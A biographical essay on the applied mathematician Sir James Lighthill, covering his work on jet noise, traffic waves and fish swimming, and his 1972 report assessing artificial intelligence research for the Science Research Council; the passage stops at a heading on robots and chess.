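# Sir James Lighthill: his career in applied mathematics and his assessment of artificial intelligence

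## From pure mathematics to jet noise, 1941–1959

Sir James Lighthill (1924–1998) was a British applied mathematician. He worked mostly on fluid dynamics, the study of how liquids and gases move, and his best-known result in the field is the theory of how moving air makes sound. He held the Beyer chair of applied mathematics at the University of Manchester from 1950, and in 1959 he became director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough, the British government's aviation research centre. He moved to a Royal Society research professorship at Imperial College London in 1964 and to the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge in 1969. From 1979 to 1989 he was Provost of University College London. Many people outside fluid dynamics know him for a 1972 report for Britain's Science Research Council, in which he judged the central part of artificial intelligence research a failure.

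Lighthill did not set out to do applied mathematics. He won a scholarship to Winchester College at twelve. He and his classmate Freeman Dyson, later a well-known physicist, were so far ahead of their year that the school let them choose what mathematics to study and read it in the original sources. Both won scholarships to Trinity College, Cambridge, at fifteen, but had to wait until 1941, when they were seventeen, to start. Pedley (2004), in *Lighthill, Sir (Michael) James*, writes that they attended only lectures meant for graduates at Cambridge, and that Lighthill was keenest on the pure mathematics of G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood. He took his degree in 1943, after a course that the war had cut to two years.

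Wartime Britain required mathematics graduates to work for the war effort. Lighthill wanted to go to Farnborough, where Nancy Dumaresq, a Cambridge mathematician whom he married in 1945, already had a post. He was sent instead to the Aerodynamics Division of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) at Teddington. Ffowcs Williams (2011) recalls in the memorial tribute *(Michael) James Lighthill 1924-1998* that he was at first "fed up" about it. Sydney Goldstein, whom he worked under there, thought fluid dynamics was a rich subject in which a talented mathematician could do a great deal. He told Lighthill to learn what he could about supersonic flow and about viscous flow, in which the fluid's internal friction matters. Lighthill quickly absorbed the pre-war work on supersonic flow, most of it by German researchers, and began to extend it. His first paper, on supersonic aerofoils in two dimensions,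 came out before he was twenty, according to Debnath (2000) in *Sir James Lighthill and modern fluid mechanics*.

Lighthill's training suited the time. Numerical work meant mechanical calculators and five-figure tables, so designers badly needed formulae, which came from mathematical analysis. Goldstein also gave him a physical insight that Hardy's lectures could not have. Pedley writes that this insight, developed under Goldstein's guidance, let Lighthill explain the essence of a theory in words to engineers and policymakers who were not mathematicians.

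In 1945 Trinity elected him to a prize fellowship on the strength of his NPL reports. He returned to Cambridge with the chance to go back to pure mathematics, but never really resumed it. Pedley attributes this to Goldstein's persuasion, and also to the influence of G. I. Taylor, the leading figure in fluid dynamics at Cambridge. Ffowcs Williams describes a slower drift, in which people Lighthill admired kept asking about his wartime work and what he might do next for aerodynamics, until he had little time or inclination for anything else. The two accounts are compatible, though the second makes it easier to see why he did not return to Hardy's kind of mathematics.

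In 1946 Goldstein took the Beyer chair at Manchester and brought Lighthill, aged twenty-two, with him as a senior lecturer. Four years later Goldstein left for Israel and Lighthill succeeded him at twenty-six. His research group there became one of the strongest in the world. David Crighton, a Cambridge applied mathematician, wrote in an obituary of Lighthill for The Independent that at one time seventeen of his Manchester students held chairs in British universities, and that Lighthill almost never put his own name on a student's paper.

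### The theory of aerodynamic sound

By 1950 jet aircraft were in service and they were extremely loud. Much of the noise comes from turbulence, the irregular, swirling motion of the air where the jet mixes with the still air around it, and would be there even if no solid part of the engine vibrated. Physicists had studied the pitch of sounds made by airflows, but hardly anyone had tried to work out how loud a given flow would be. Lighthill (1952) wrote in *On sound generated aerodynamically* that nobody could confidently estimate the intensity of such sound even to within a factor of 1,000. He hoped to reduce this to a factor of about 10, which is small compared with the range of intensities of interest, a factor of at least 10¹⁴.

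Lighthill compared the real, moving air with an imaginary body of air at rest, and treated every difference between them as a source of sound. The method starts from two exact equations. The first expresses the conservation of mass, which means that the density in a small region rises only if more air flows in than out.

∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρvᵢ)/∂xᵢ = 0

Here ρ is the density of the air, t is time, xᵢ is position along one of three perpendicular axes (i = 1, 2 or 3) and vᵢ is the velocity along that axis. An index that appears twice in a term means that the term is summed over all three axes. The second equation is the corresponding balance for momentum, which changes in a region when forces act on its boundary or when moving air carries momentum across it.

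∂(ρvᵢ)/∂t + ∂(ρvᵢvⱼ + pᵢⱼ)/∂xⱼ = 0

The term pᵢⱼ represents the stresses in the air from pressure and viscous friction, and ρvᵢvⱼ represents the momentum the flow carries.

In still air, with only faint sound passing through it, the momentum equation is much simpler. The term ρvᵢvⱼ is negligible, and changes in pressure are just c₀² times changes in density, where c₀ is the speed of sound in the undisturbed air. So Lighthill rewrote the exact equation with this simple term on the left and moved everything else to the right:

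∂(ρvᵢ)/∂t + c₀² ∂ρ/∂xᵢ = −∂Tᵢⱼ/∂xⱼ, where Tᵢⱼ = ρvᵢvⱼ + pᵢⱼ − c₀²ρδᵢⱼ

(δᵢⱼ equals 1 if i and j are the same and 0 otherwise.) The last step removes the velocity from the left-hand side. Differentiate the mass equation with respect to time, differentiate the momentum equation with respect to xᵢ, and subtract:

∂²ρ/∂t² − c₀²∇²ρ = ∂²Tᵢⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The symbol ∇² means the sum of the second derivatives along the three axes. If the right side were zero, this would be the ordinary equation for sound waves in still air. The Tᵢⱼ term makes it the equation for sound in still air that is being squeezed and sheared by external stresses Tᵢⱼ. The equation is exact, because it only rearranges the equations of motion.

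The equation is exact, but Tᵢⱼ contains the density and velocity of the real flow, including any sound in it, so one must already know the flow to calculate the sound. Lighthill argued that one can usually estimate the flow while ignoring the sound, because the sound is far too weak to disturb the flow that produces it. The exception is a flow with a resonator close by, as in a flute or an organ pipe. Tᵢⱼ is nearly zero outside the jet. Inside a fairly slow jet at about the temperature of its surroundings, it is close to ρ₀vᵢvⱼ, where ρ₀ is the density of the undisturbed air.

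#### Why turbulence is a poor source of sound

The two space derivatives in front of Tᵢⱼ determine how efficiently the flow radiates. A siren pushes puffs of air into its surroundings, and acousticians call such a fluctuating supply of mass a simple source. A vibrating solid adds no air but exerts a fluctuating force, which makes it a dipole, equivalent to two simple sources side by side, one pushing out while the other draws in. Turbulence away from any surface creates no mass, and nothing outside the air pushes on it, so it can only pass momentum from one patch of air to the next. Every force on one side of a small element of air comes with an equal and opposite force on the other side, and these opposed dipoles form a quadrupole.

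The sounds from opposed sources nearly cancel. Some sound escapes only because signals from the near and far sides of an eddy (a single swirl in the turbulence) must leave at slightly different moments to reach a listener together, and the eddy changes a little in between. The longer the wavelength compared with the eddy, the less the eddy changes in that time and the more completely the sounds cancel. George Stokes had used the same idea in the nineteenth century to explain why a bell sounds fainter when hydrogen is added to the air around it. Sound travels faster in the mixture, which lengthens the waves, so more of the air just moves back and forth near the bell. The cancellation happens twice in a quadrupole. This is also why Lighthill refused to approximate early. A small error at the start, such as treating eddies as vibrating spheres, would introduce a false dipole that could easily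 drown out the true sound.

#### The eighth-power law

To get from the wave equation to a law for loudness, take a jet with speed U and width L.

- The stresses Tᵢⱼ are proportional to ρ₀U², and they fluctuate at frequencies proportional to U/L.
- Far away, the density change in a sound wave from quadrupoles depends on the second time derivative of Tᵢⱼ, added up over the volume of the flow and divided by c₀⁴ and by the distance x. The two time derivatives bring in (U/L)² and the volume brings in L³.
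- Multiplying these together gives density changes proportional to ρ₀(U/c₀)⁴(L/x).
- The intensity of sound is c₀³/ρ₀ times the mean square of the density change. Adding it up over a large sphere, whose area grows as x², removes the distance.

The total sound power is therefore

P ∝ ρ₀U⁸L²/c₀⁵

The flow needs energy at a rate proportional to ρ₀U³L², so the fraction that becomes sound grows as M⁵, where M = U/c₀ is the Mach number. Experiments by J. H. Gerrard suggested a coefficient of about 10⁻⁴. Close to the speed of sound, the flow would therefore radiate only about one part in ten thousand of the energy as sound, and at half that speed about three parts in a million.

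Under this law, halving the speed of a jet while keeping its width the same reduces the sound power by a factor of 2⁸, or 256. This is a cut of 24 dB, since the decibel scale is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power ratio. But thrust is proportional to ρ₀U²L², so it falls to a quarter. To restore it, the jet must be twice as wide, which multiplies the sound power by 4. The net reduction for the same thrust is therefore 64-fold, or 18 dB.

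Engine designers did move towards wide, slow jets. In a turbofan with a high bypass ratio, most of the air goes around the hot core of the engine instead of through it and leaves at a lower speed. Lighthill's law gave makers a measure of how much quieter such engines would be, but the engines also burn less fuel, as Lighthill (1992) notes in *A General Introduction to Aeroacoustics and Atmospheric Sound*. In the example, the energy that goes into the jet each second, proportional to ρ₀U³L², is halved as well. The Independent is therefore probably oversimplifying when it credits the law with motivating this trend.

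#### What the law assumes

The wave equation in Lighthill's 1952 theory is exact, but the eighth-power law is an estimate, so Ffowcs Williams's praise of the theory for making no approximation is true only of the equation. Lighthill presented the law as an estimate, writing of "some high power, near the eighth", and expected careful experiments to find departures from it. The law applies to comparisons between jets of the same shape, in subsonic flow with no solid surface nearby. It assumes that their typical frequencies are proportional to U/L and that their temperature is near that of the surroundings.

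The last two conditions matter most in practice. If the flow exerts a fluctuating force on a solid body, the body radiates sound as a dipole, with a power that grows only as U⁶. At low speeds this is much louder than the quadrupole sound, which Lighthill says may then be negligible. Sharp edges make the sound louder still, with a power that grows as U⁵. Once a jet exceeds about twice the speed of sound, the fraction of its energy that becomes sound levels off at about one per cent or a little less, so the sound power grows roughly as U³.

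One formula in the 1952 paper was wrong when applied to a jet. The stream carries its eddies along at a speed V, a little over half the exit speed, and a moving source sends more sound forwards than backwards. To account for this, Lighthill multiplied the intensity at an angle θ to the direction of motion by (1 − (V/c₀) cos θ)⁻⁶. Shôn Ffowcs Williams, who later wrote the memorial tribute, found as a doctoral student that the exponent should be −5.

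The difference comes from counting eddies. The factor enters the amplitude of the sound from one eddy three times, twice through the raised frequency and once because the eddy is effectively longer when signals from its front and back have to arrive together. Intensity is the square of amplitude, so the factor enters it six times. But if each eddy effectively takes up more room, a given volume of jet holds fewer of them, and one factor drops out, leaving five. For eddies moving at half the speed of sound, the intensity straight ahead rises 32-fold instead of 64-fold, a difference of 3 dB. Lighthill agreed with the correction and submitted Ffowcs Williams's paper to the Royal Society himself. In his 1992 survey, he gave the fifth power and credited Ffowcs Williams with it.

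#### How he wrote it

According to The Independent, Lighthill worked out the essential mathematics in two weeks but held the paper back for sixteen months because he feared that engine designers would not understand its implications. He spent the time working backwards from the conclusions and simplifying. Temple (1951), in *Referee's report by George Frederick James Temple*, recommended that the Royal Society publish the paper, which he found "interesting and important", but he called its "literary mannerisms" "annoying" and doubted whether it was worth asking Lighthill to change them.

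Lighthill took the great nineteenth-century physicists as models for his prose. Crighton (1999), in *Sir James Lighthill*, quotes him as saying, "Some of Stokes' papers are just an absolute joy to read." In the text of the 1952 paper, Lighthill credits Stokes with the key physical idea and refers the reader to Lord Rayleigh's *Theory of Sound*, though the paper has no reference list and several obituaries remark that it neither had nor needed any references. A second part, on turbulence and jets, followed in 1954. By then the Royal Society had made him a fellow, at twenty-nine, and the subject he had begun soon became known as aeroacoustics.

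### Other work at Manchester

Much of his other research in these years concerned waves that change shape as they travel. He studied shock waves, the abrupt jumps in pressure that form in supersonic flow, and how they interact with the thin layer of slowed air next to a solid surface. A hundred-page chapter of 1956, written for G. I. Taylor's seventieth birthday, opened up nonlinear acoustics, the theory of sounds so strong that their crests travel faster than their troughs and the wave steepens towards a shock. In 1955 he and Gerald Whitham, a former student, had published a related theory of floods and road traffic. For traffic, the theory assumes only that cars do not appear or vanish on a stretch of road and that the number passing per hour, q, depends on the number per mile, k. A small change in density then travels along the road at the speed dq/dk, which is slower than the cars because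 drivers slow down as the road fills. On a crowded road, where adding cars reduces the flow, dq/dk is negative and the disturbance moves backwards, so a driver can meet a slowdown long after its cause has gone. Where light traffic runs into dense traffic, the waves pile up into a shock, which is the tail of a queue. For a river, the volume of water replaces the count of cars, and the flood wave moves faster than the water.

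## Farnborough, Imperial College and the Lucasian chair, 1959–1979

Lighthill was thirty-five when he left Manchester to become director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough. Pedley calls him an unexpected choice. The establishment had about 8,000 staff on several sites, including 1,400 scientists and engineers. According to Ffowcs Williams, friends worried that administration would clutter a magnificent mind, but Lighthill put most of his energy into the science. He critically read every report the establishment produced, kept publishing his own research and started a series of director's memoranda. One was about the scientific future of aeronautics, and another was about how to write up results quickly and well.

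During his five years the RAE did major work on vertical take-off, which led to the Harrier jump jet, and on supersonic transport, which led to Concorde. It also developed systems that could land an aircraft automatically in any weather. Lighthill worked on the aerodynamics of Concorde's slender triangular wing and chaired a working party on cheap short-range air travel that reported in January 1964. He set up a strong space department, which later declined because the government did not support it, and worked with the Post Office on the commercial use of communications satellites. It is hard to say how much of this was his own doing, since many people contributed to aircraft programmes of that size. Ffowcs Williams thinks that science at the RAE benefited most from him, and recalls that the morale of the scientific staff rose spectacularly.

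Pedley, who had been a student of Lighthill's at Imperial College and admired him, makes one serious criticism, that in hindsight both the RAE and Lighthill failed to recognise how important computers would be in aerodynamic design. Lighthill did know about computers. His last numbered memorandum listed in Harper and Powell's *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill* (2009) is titled "Computers in the Work of the R.A.E.", but he wrote it in May 1964, three months after he had resigned. His training in the days of mechanical calculators may partly explain why he did not recognise their importance earlier.

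The Royal Society had offered him a research professorship in June 1963, and he sent in his resignation the following February. The Independent quotes him as saying that he wouldn't change his time at Farnborough for anything. But in August 1964 he wrote to the head civil servant at the Ministry of Aviation that he had been "the general who won all his battles except the last one". He added that he had lost the war and could console himself that he had "wasted only five years" of his life. Harper and Powell do not explain what the last battle was.

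### The "extra boundary condition"

On 1 November 1962 Lighthill told the RAE's chemists, metallurgists and physicists that the need to be useful was an "extra boundary condition" on research. The term comes from mathematics. The equations of fluid motion have infinitely many solutions, and to find the flow around a particular wing one must add conditions at the edges, such as that no air passes through the wing's surface. Mathematicians do not usually resent such conditions, because without them the problem has no definite answer. On this reading, the metaphor implies that a practical purpose helps shape research.

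Agar (2020) argues in *What is science for?* that Lighthill held throughout his career to the principle that the best research is tightly coupled to solving practical problems. This differed sharply from the outlook of the pure mathematician Hardy, who had written without apology in 1940, "I have never done anything 'useful'".

Lighthill used the same metaphor in 1962 in an after-dinner speech in Bristol, at the annual colloquium for applied mathematicians that he had started from Manchester. He said that an applied mathematician had to span a quadrilateral whose corners were rigorous mathematical reasoning, full numerical computation, the equivalent physical argument and application to a practical problem, and had to forge the links between them. So computation had a place in his picture of the subject, even if Pedley is right that he underrated it in aircraft design. Lighthill also said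 that at least some members of a successful school of applied mathematics must be in close contact with areas "where the work is successfully applied".

#### The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications

In his Bristol speech, Lighthill proposed a professional institute for applied mathematicians, whom he thought the existing national societies served badly. Nearly 300 people came to a meeting about it at the next colloquium, in Liverpool in 1963, and almost all supported him.

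The resulting Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA) was the work of two groups, though some biographies credit it to Lighthill alone. Combridge, a member of its first council, gives a fuller account in *Origins of the Institute of Mathematics and Its Applications*. Alfred Geary, head of mathematics at a London technical college, had chaired a separate committee with much the same aim since 1959. It had spent years negotiating with the older societies, some of which worried about rivalry or about the place of pure mathematics. The two groups met at the Royal Society in April 1963, at Lighthill's invitation, and agreed on a constitution. Geary and nine of his committee then joined Lighthill and four colleagues on a provisional council. Ffowcs Williams is sure that Lighthill's drive brought the institute into being, and it may well have, but Geary did much of the groundwork.

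The institute dates from 1964, and Combridge reports that its certificate of registration as a company was dated 23 April that year. The year 1965 probably comes from obituaries that give Lighthill's term as first president as 1965–67. Those dates also look wrong, because the University of St Andrews' *Presidents of the Institute of Mathematics and Its Applications* gives 1964–1966, and Lighthill wrote the same years on his folder of presidential letters.

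#### The minority report on fusion

In 1966 Lighthill applied his principle outside his own field, as a member of a panel under F. A. Vick that the UK Atomic Energy Authority had asked to review the Culham Laboratory. The laboratory studied plasmas (gases so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms) and the possibility of generating power by nuclear fusion, and the panel was to recommend the size and scope of its programme. Lighthill and F. E. Jones, of the electronics company Mullard, disagreed with the other members and wrote a minority report that opposed the work on fusion power and proposed moving staff to industrial problems.

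Jones was a natural ally. He had led the team that developed Oboe, a wartime radio system for guiding bombers, and had been a deputy director of the RAE before Lighthill's time. In 1967 he helped persuade the Royal Society to create a medal for applied science. Lighthill knew some of the physics, since he had taught a course on plasmas at Manchester.

Their position seems consistent with the belief in practical research that Lighthill had expressed in his Bristol speech, where he asked for contact with places already applying the work successfully. A fusion power station was a practical aim, but no one was yet applying fusion power. His principle therefore tends to count against research whose use is large but distant. Whether that is a strength or a weakness depends on how well anyone can predict how far off a use is.

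He taught by the same principle. ICMI's *Michael James Lighthill* describes his 1971 presidential address to the Mathematical Association, on the art of teaching people to apply mathematics. He wanted lessons to include many concrete examples and at least one long, connected case treated in depth. He also wanted pupils to learn that "no-one can expect to solve the whole of any problem mathematically". In a 1977 lecture he was still complaining of the wide gap between even difficult examination questions and even easy real-world problems.

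### Biology at Imperial College

Lighthill held his Royal Society research professorship at Imperial College London from 1964 to 1969, and for most of that time he was also a secretary of the Royal Society. He wrote on waves and on rotating fluids, which matter for the atmosphere and the oceans. His main new interest was the fluid dynamics of living things, which occupied him for more than fifteen years.

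In November 1964 Colin Caro, a physiologist at St Thomas's Hospital Medical School, approached Lighthill about working with a mathematician. This led to the Physiological Flow Studies Unit, which opened in Imperial's aeronautics department in 1966 with Caro as director. Physiologists, doctors and physical scientists worked there together to study blood flow in the arteries and air flow in the lungs. Lighthill lectured to the medical people on physics and mathematics, and he insisted that mathematicians who wanted to enter the field first master the biology. Pedley considers the unit Lighthill's main administrative achievement at Imperial. It is now part of the college's Department of Biomedical Engineering.

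Lighthill collected this work in *Mathematical Biofluiddynamics* (1975). The first half covers how living things move through water and air, from microbes with beating hairs and tails to fish, birds and insects. The second half covers breathing, the pulse, arterial disease and the flow of blood through the smallest vessels.

#### How a slender fish swims

Lighthill developed his theory of how fish swim before he took the Imperial post. He wrote "Note on the Swimming of Slender Fish" as an RAE memorandum in March 1960, and the *Journal of Fluid Mechanics* published it that year as a twelve-page paper. Pedley writes that it foreshadowed all the main mechanisms in Lighthill's later surveys of the subject.

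Eloy and Michelin (2024) explain in *Flow associated with Lighthill's elongated-body theory* that a fish bending from side to side experiences both drag and a reactive force, which arises because the fish has to accelerate the water beside it. Lighthill calculated the reactive force. He assumed a fish much longer than it is deep, so that the water near any point flows mainly around the body. He could then cut the flow into thin slices along the fish and treat each as two-dimensional. The mass of water that a slice of fish must push along when it moves sideways is called its added mass. For a thin body of depth s, this is about m = πρs²/4 per unit length, where ρ is the density of water. This equals the mass of a cylinder of water of diameter s, or nearly 8 kg per metre for a tail 10 cm deep.

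Suppose the fish swims at a steady speed U, and let h be the sideways displacement of its body at distance x from the head and time t. Lecture notes from Imperial College London give the sideways velocity of the water at the body as

w = ∂h/∂t + U ∂h/∂x

The first term is the sideways motion of the body itself. The second is there because water slides backwards along a body that lies at a slant. Now let the fish send a wave of constant height down its body at speed V, measured relative to the fish. For such a wave ∂h/∂x = −(1/V) ∂h/∂t, and so

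w = (1 − U/V) ∂h/∂t

If the wave travels as fast as the fish swims (V = U), w is zero. The bends stay still in the water, and the fish moves along them like a train on a winding track, without pushing the water. If the wave travels faster than the fish swims, the bends move backwards at speed V − U and push the water.

The thrust follows from an energy balance at the tail, where the water leaves the fish. Write q² for the average of (∂h/∂t)² there.

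- The fish works at an average rate of mU times the average of w ∂h/∂t, which is mUq²(1 − U/V).
- The water carries away kinetic energy at an average rate of ½mU times the average of w², which is ½mUq²(1 − U/V)².
- The difference drives the fish forwards. Dividing it by U gives the thrust, ½mq²(1 − U²/V²).

The efficiency is the useful power, thrust times speed, divided by the rate of working:

efficiency = ½(1 + U/V)

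In the 1960 paper Lighthill recommended a wave speed of about 5/4 of the swimming speed. The ratio of swimming speed to wave speed, U/V, is then 0.8, and the efficiency is 90 per cent. The water takes up only a fifth of the tail's sideways velocity, so it carries off little energy.

A slower wave would be more efficient still but give less thrust. At V = 1.05U the efficiency is almost 98 per cent, while the factor (1 − U²/V²) drops from 0.36 to 0.09. To get the same thrust, the fish would have to move its tail from side to side about twice as fast.

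The 90 per cent figure was calculated for an ideal case. It assumes small sideways movements, counts friction in the water only as the drag that the thrust has to overcome, and leaves out energy lost in the fish's muscles. A real fish cannot use a wave of constant height along its whole body without throwing its head about, so Lighthill let the height grow from zero over the front part to a maximum at the tail. Cheng and Blickhan point out that he wanted this growth to have almost stopped by the end of the tail, because any growth remaining there lowers the thrust without reducing the work. The body should also bend both ways at once, so that the sideways forces roughly balance and do not swing the fish round. The tail must be deep enough, since the added mass grows as the square of its depth. In 1971 Lighthill extended the theory to large movements.

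### The Lucasian chair

In 1969 Lighthill succeeded Paul Dirac as Lucasian professor at Cambridge, and Stephen Hawking followed him in 1979. Earlier holders of the chair included Isaac Newton and George Stokes, whose prose Lighthill admired. Ffowcs Williams remembers that Lighthill was "thrilled to bits" to join them. Lighthill lectured at nine in the morning, six days a week. When he taught animal flight he acted out the movements, including the "clap and fling" of the tiny wasp *Encarsia formosa*, which claps its wings together and flings them apart to get far more lift than ordinary aerodynamics would allow.

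His main book from these years was the advanced textbook *Waves in Fluids* (1978). It treats four types of wave in depth: sound, waves that travel in one dimension (as in a pipe or channel), waves on the surface of water, and internal waves, which travel within a fluid whose density varies with height. Lighthill chose these four so that he could develop the general ideas of wave science one after another. He also studied the monsoon and encouraged research on it in India.

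Cambridge did not fully satisfy Lighthill. Ffowcs Williams says he grew bored after the death of a close colleague, and Pedley says he missed the wider influence he could have as the head of a large organisation. He still did a good deal of public work. In 1971 the Queen knighted him, and he became president of the International Commission on Mathematical Instruction and joined the board of the Post Office part-time. He left the board at the end of 1974 because he had come to think that its duties were incompatible with being a professor. He also reported on postgraduate training, long-distance telephone dialling and control engineering for various committees, and on artificial intelligence at the request of the Science Research Council (SRC).

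## How he was asked to assess AI, and what he reported, 1971–1972

By the early 1970s the SRC was receiving a growing number of grant applications for artificial intelligence (AI) research from people in several disciplines. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives this as the reason the council wanted an overview of the field. The American AI researcher McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, likewise writes that the purpose of this overview was to help the council decide on requests for support.

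Money and a quarrel at Edinburgh also played a part. Chilton Computing's online edition of the *Lighthill Report* mentions pressure from Edinburgh to buy a DEC10, the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), Sussex, the other main British centre, was also pushing for expensive American hardware, and the SRC seems to have worried about the cost.

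AI at Edinburgh had begun in 1963 in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square, where Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who was then Reader in Surgical Science, set up a small research group. The group became the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966. Michie persuaded two Cambridge scientists to join him, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. Longuet-Higgins had become interested in how the brain stores and retrieves information. The three never agreed on the department's purpose. Michie mainly wanted to learn how to design intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computer models to understand the mind. The research groups also competed for computer time. Gregory had done much of the routine administration, and when he left for Bristol in 1970 there was friction over who should take it on. The university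 turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee and made each research group its own department, but the tensions continued.

Jim Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) says outright that the SRC learned of this discord and responded by inviting Lighthill to review the field. Howe had taken over Gregory's group and was one of the people Lighthill consulted, so he was well placed to know, but not neutral. His explanation is compatible with the others, because paying for a large computer at Edinburgh would have meant backing a school whose senior members disagreed about its aims.

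### Flowers's letter and Lighthill's inquiry

The physicist Brian Flowers, who chaired the SRC, wrote to Lighthill about AI on 20 September 1971. Lighthill was reluctant at first, but agreed on the understanding that he would only describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. Agar traced the correspondence in Lighthill's papers.

Lighthill's papers contain a list of people to approach, including computer scientists, neurobiologists and experts on speech. In the report he names 51 people whose publications, letters or conversation had helped him, among them Michie, Gregory, Longuet-Higgins and several leading Americans. He also visited Edinburgh. On 16 February 1972 he wrote to Michie, and two days later to A. H. Cook, an Edinburgh professor about to move to a chair at Cambridge. Agar suggests that Cook may have briefed Lighthill especially frankly because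 he was leaving Edinburgh.

Lighthill later said the work took 39 whole days. That is about eight working weeks, which fits the two months he mentions. He charged £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. He submitted the report to Flowers in March 1972.

The published text is dated July 1972. Lighthill says in it that he left out all his specific comments on British research in the field, so July is probably the date of the edited version. Because of this omission, the only AI programs he discusses individually are American, and readers could not learn what he had told the SRC about Edinburgh. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote a reply in August. The SRC printed the report, this reply and three further comments together as a "paper symposium", *Artificial intelligence* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), which came out in April.

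#### Was the report independent?

Lighthill called his report independent, and it was in the sense that he did not work in AI and had no grant in the field to protect. But Agar argues that the SRC gave him a preliminary steer, and Bushell, who relies on Agar's work, calls it quite a strong one about what the report should find. Choosing Lighthill was itself a kind of steer, since anyone who knew his minority report on the Culham fusion laboratory could have guessed how he would judge research with large but distant aims. After he submitted the report, there were plans for a group of seven, including Lighthill, that Flowers would chair.

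It is harder to show that the steer changed his conclusions. He had held for at least a decade that good research stays close to practical problems, and that principle alone would have led him to most of the same conclusions. Much of his evidence consists of disappointments that he said AI researchers themselves had admitted. He also wanted public disagreement. He wrote that military agencies paid for much AI research in the United States, and that scientists with that kind of funding tended to present a united front in the hope of increasing the total funding. He thought a poorer country could not allow this and that the SRC should compare several informed views before deciding. The report was probably independent of the AI researchers, but much less independent of the council that commissioned it.

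### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines for specific tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech, translating, assembling products or proving theorems. Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, used computers to build theories of how brains and minds work, so that scientists could compare those theories with experimental results.

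Category B lay between the other two, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" broadly, for any automatic device that mimics some human functions without replacing people in a useful activity. A chess program was therefore a robot, although it had no body. Researchers justified such work by what it could contribute to the other two categories. General lessons about automatic devices might help engineers, and a machine that mimicked a human ability might help psychologists explain it.

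Lighthill argued that automation (category A) had more in common with control engineering and general computer science than with brain research (category C), and that brain research was closer to psychology and neurobiology than to automation. Both dealt with "pattern recognition" and "learning", but he thought the shared words exaggerated the overlap, because a practical machine need not do a task the way a brain does. Only a successful bridge between them (category B) would make them one field. Without it, the SRC could fund them separately and universities could put them in separate departments. This mattered for Edinburgh, where people with both kinds of aim had shared a department.

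Agar finds it ironic that Lighthill's picture of the field closely resembles an earlier one by Michie. In a report for the SRC on computing in 1964, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the resemblance is so close that Lighthill must have taken his picture from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

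The definition of category B would make the work left in it look like failure, however well the research had gone. Its robots by definition do nothing useful, so a robot that became useful would move to category A, and one that explained something about the mind could move to category C. Lighthill expected robots for engineering assembly to end up in A and robots that modelled human language or problem solving to end up in C.

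He also speculated about why people liked building robots. He wrote that some people had argued that men do creative work to compensate for being unable to give birth, and he noted that most robots played games, did puzzles and built towers of bricks, as children do. He called the hypothesis highly uncertain, and the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments in AI: researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows far faster.

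Suppose a program is looking for a proof and can apply any of 10 rules at each step.

- There are 10⁶, or a million, possible sequences of six steps, and 10¹², or a million million, of twelve steps.
- If the program knows 100 rules instead of 10, there are already 10¹² sequences of six steps. Ten times the knowledge has made the search a million times longer.
- With 10 rules, a computer that is 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

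The last point is why Lighthill wrote that the explosion rapidly cancels out the advantages of greater computer power.

The way around it was to use heuristics. A heuristic is generally a rule of thumb, but Lighthill used the word more narrowly for a method that relies on a large amount of human experience with the type of problem. If such experience let the program discard all but two of the rules at each step, only 2¹², or 4,096, sequences of twelve steps would remain. Lighthill concluded that programs worked only when programmers had put in a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. He thought this was a serious setback for the more extreme hopes for AI, since the intelligence came from people and the program would not carry over to other problems.

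### The evidence

#### Automation

Lighthill judged category A against what industry had achieved with conventional methods. His main example was automatic landing, which he knew from the RAE. Landing a large aircraft takes intricate skill, but a British company had used classical control technology to build a system that did it better than people. The Air Registration Board had accepted that the system's failure rate was below one in ten million. Another British firm was successfully using conventional programming to analyse microscope images.

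In his view, AI had done much worse. Recognising printed characters had gone fairly well, though with surprising difficulty, but recognising handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Speech recognition worked only with a very small vocabulary, and he considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". Machine translation had produced very little of use despite enormous spending, as the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 1966. Programs seemed to handle language only when they stored detailed knowledge of the text's subject, so he doubted that anyone could build a translator versatile enough to sell.

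The comparison with industry is not quite fair in some of these cases, because conventional engineering could land an aircraft but, like AI, could not translate a book.

The combinatorial explosion hindered theorem proving most directly. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped to turn results from mathematical logic into general procedures for finding proofs by computer. The number of possibilities was too large, and they were moving to heuristic methods. Those methods did not combine easily with logic, because logicians like to store knowledge as a set of axioms, which Lighthill said was inconvenient for practical programs.

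His best example of success was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. It listed the possible structures in order of plausibility. Lighthill attributed its relatively good results to the extremely careful study of how structures relate to spectra. He also gave AI credit for new programming languages that had proved valuable well outside the field. Some of them could backtrack automatically, returning to an earlier point to try another approach when one failed.

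#### Brain research

Lighthill was kinder to category C, although he said its most general studies had also disappointed. Computer models had helped psychologists rule out theories that could not be made to work. The best modellers knew the experimental data well, and he warned against "the besetting applied-mathematics sin" of not bothering to master the facts. He had made the same demand of mathematicians who took up physiology at Imperial College.

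He also saw a role for more speculative theorists, including those who studied what kinds of neural network could recall associations or classify things. But some of the most remarkable discoveries about the visual cortex had needed no computer models. He rejected one proposed application, computer programs that would teach by generating new lessons in ordinary language, as too early for the 1970s.

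#### Robots and chess

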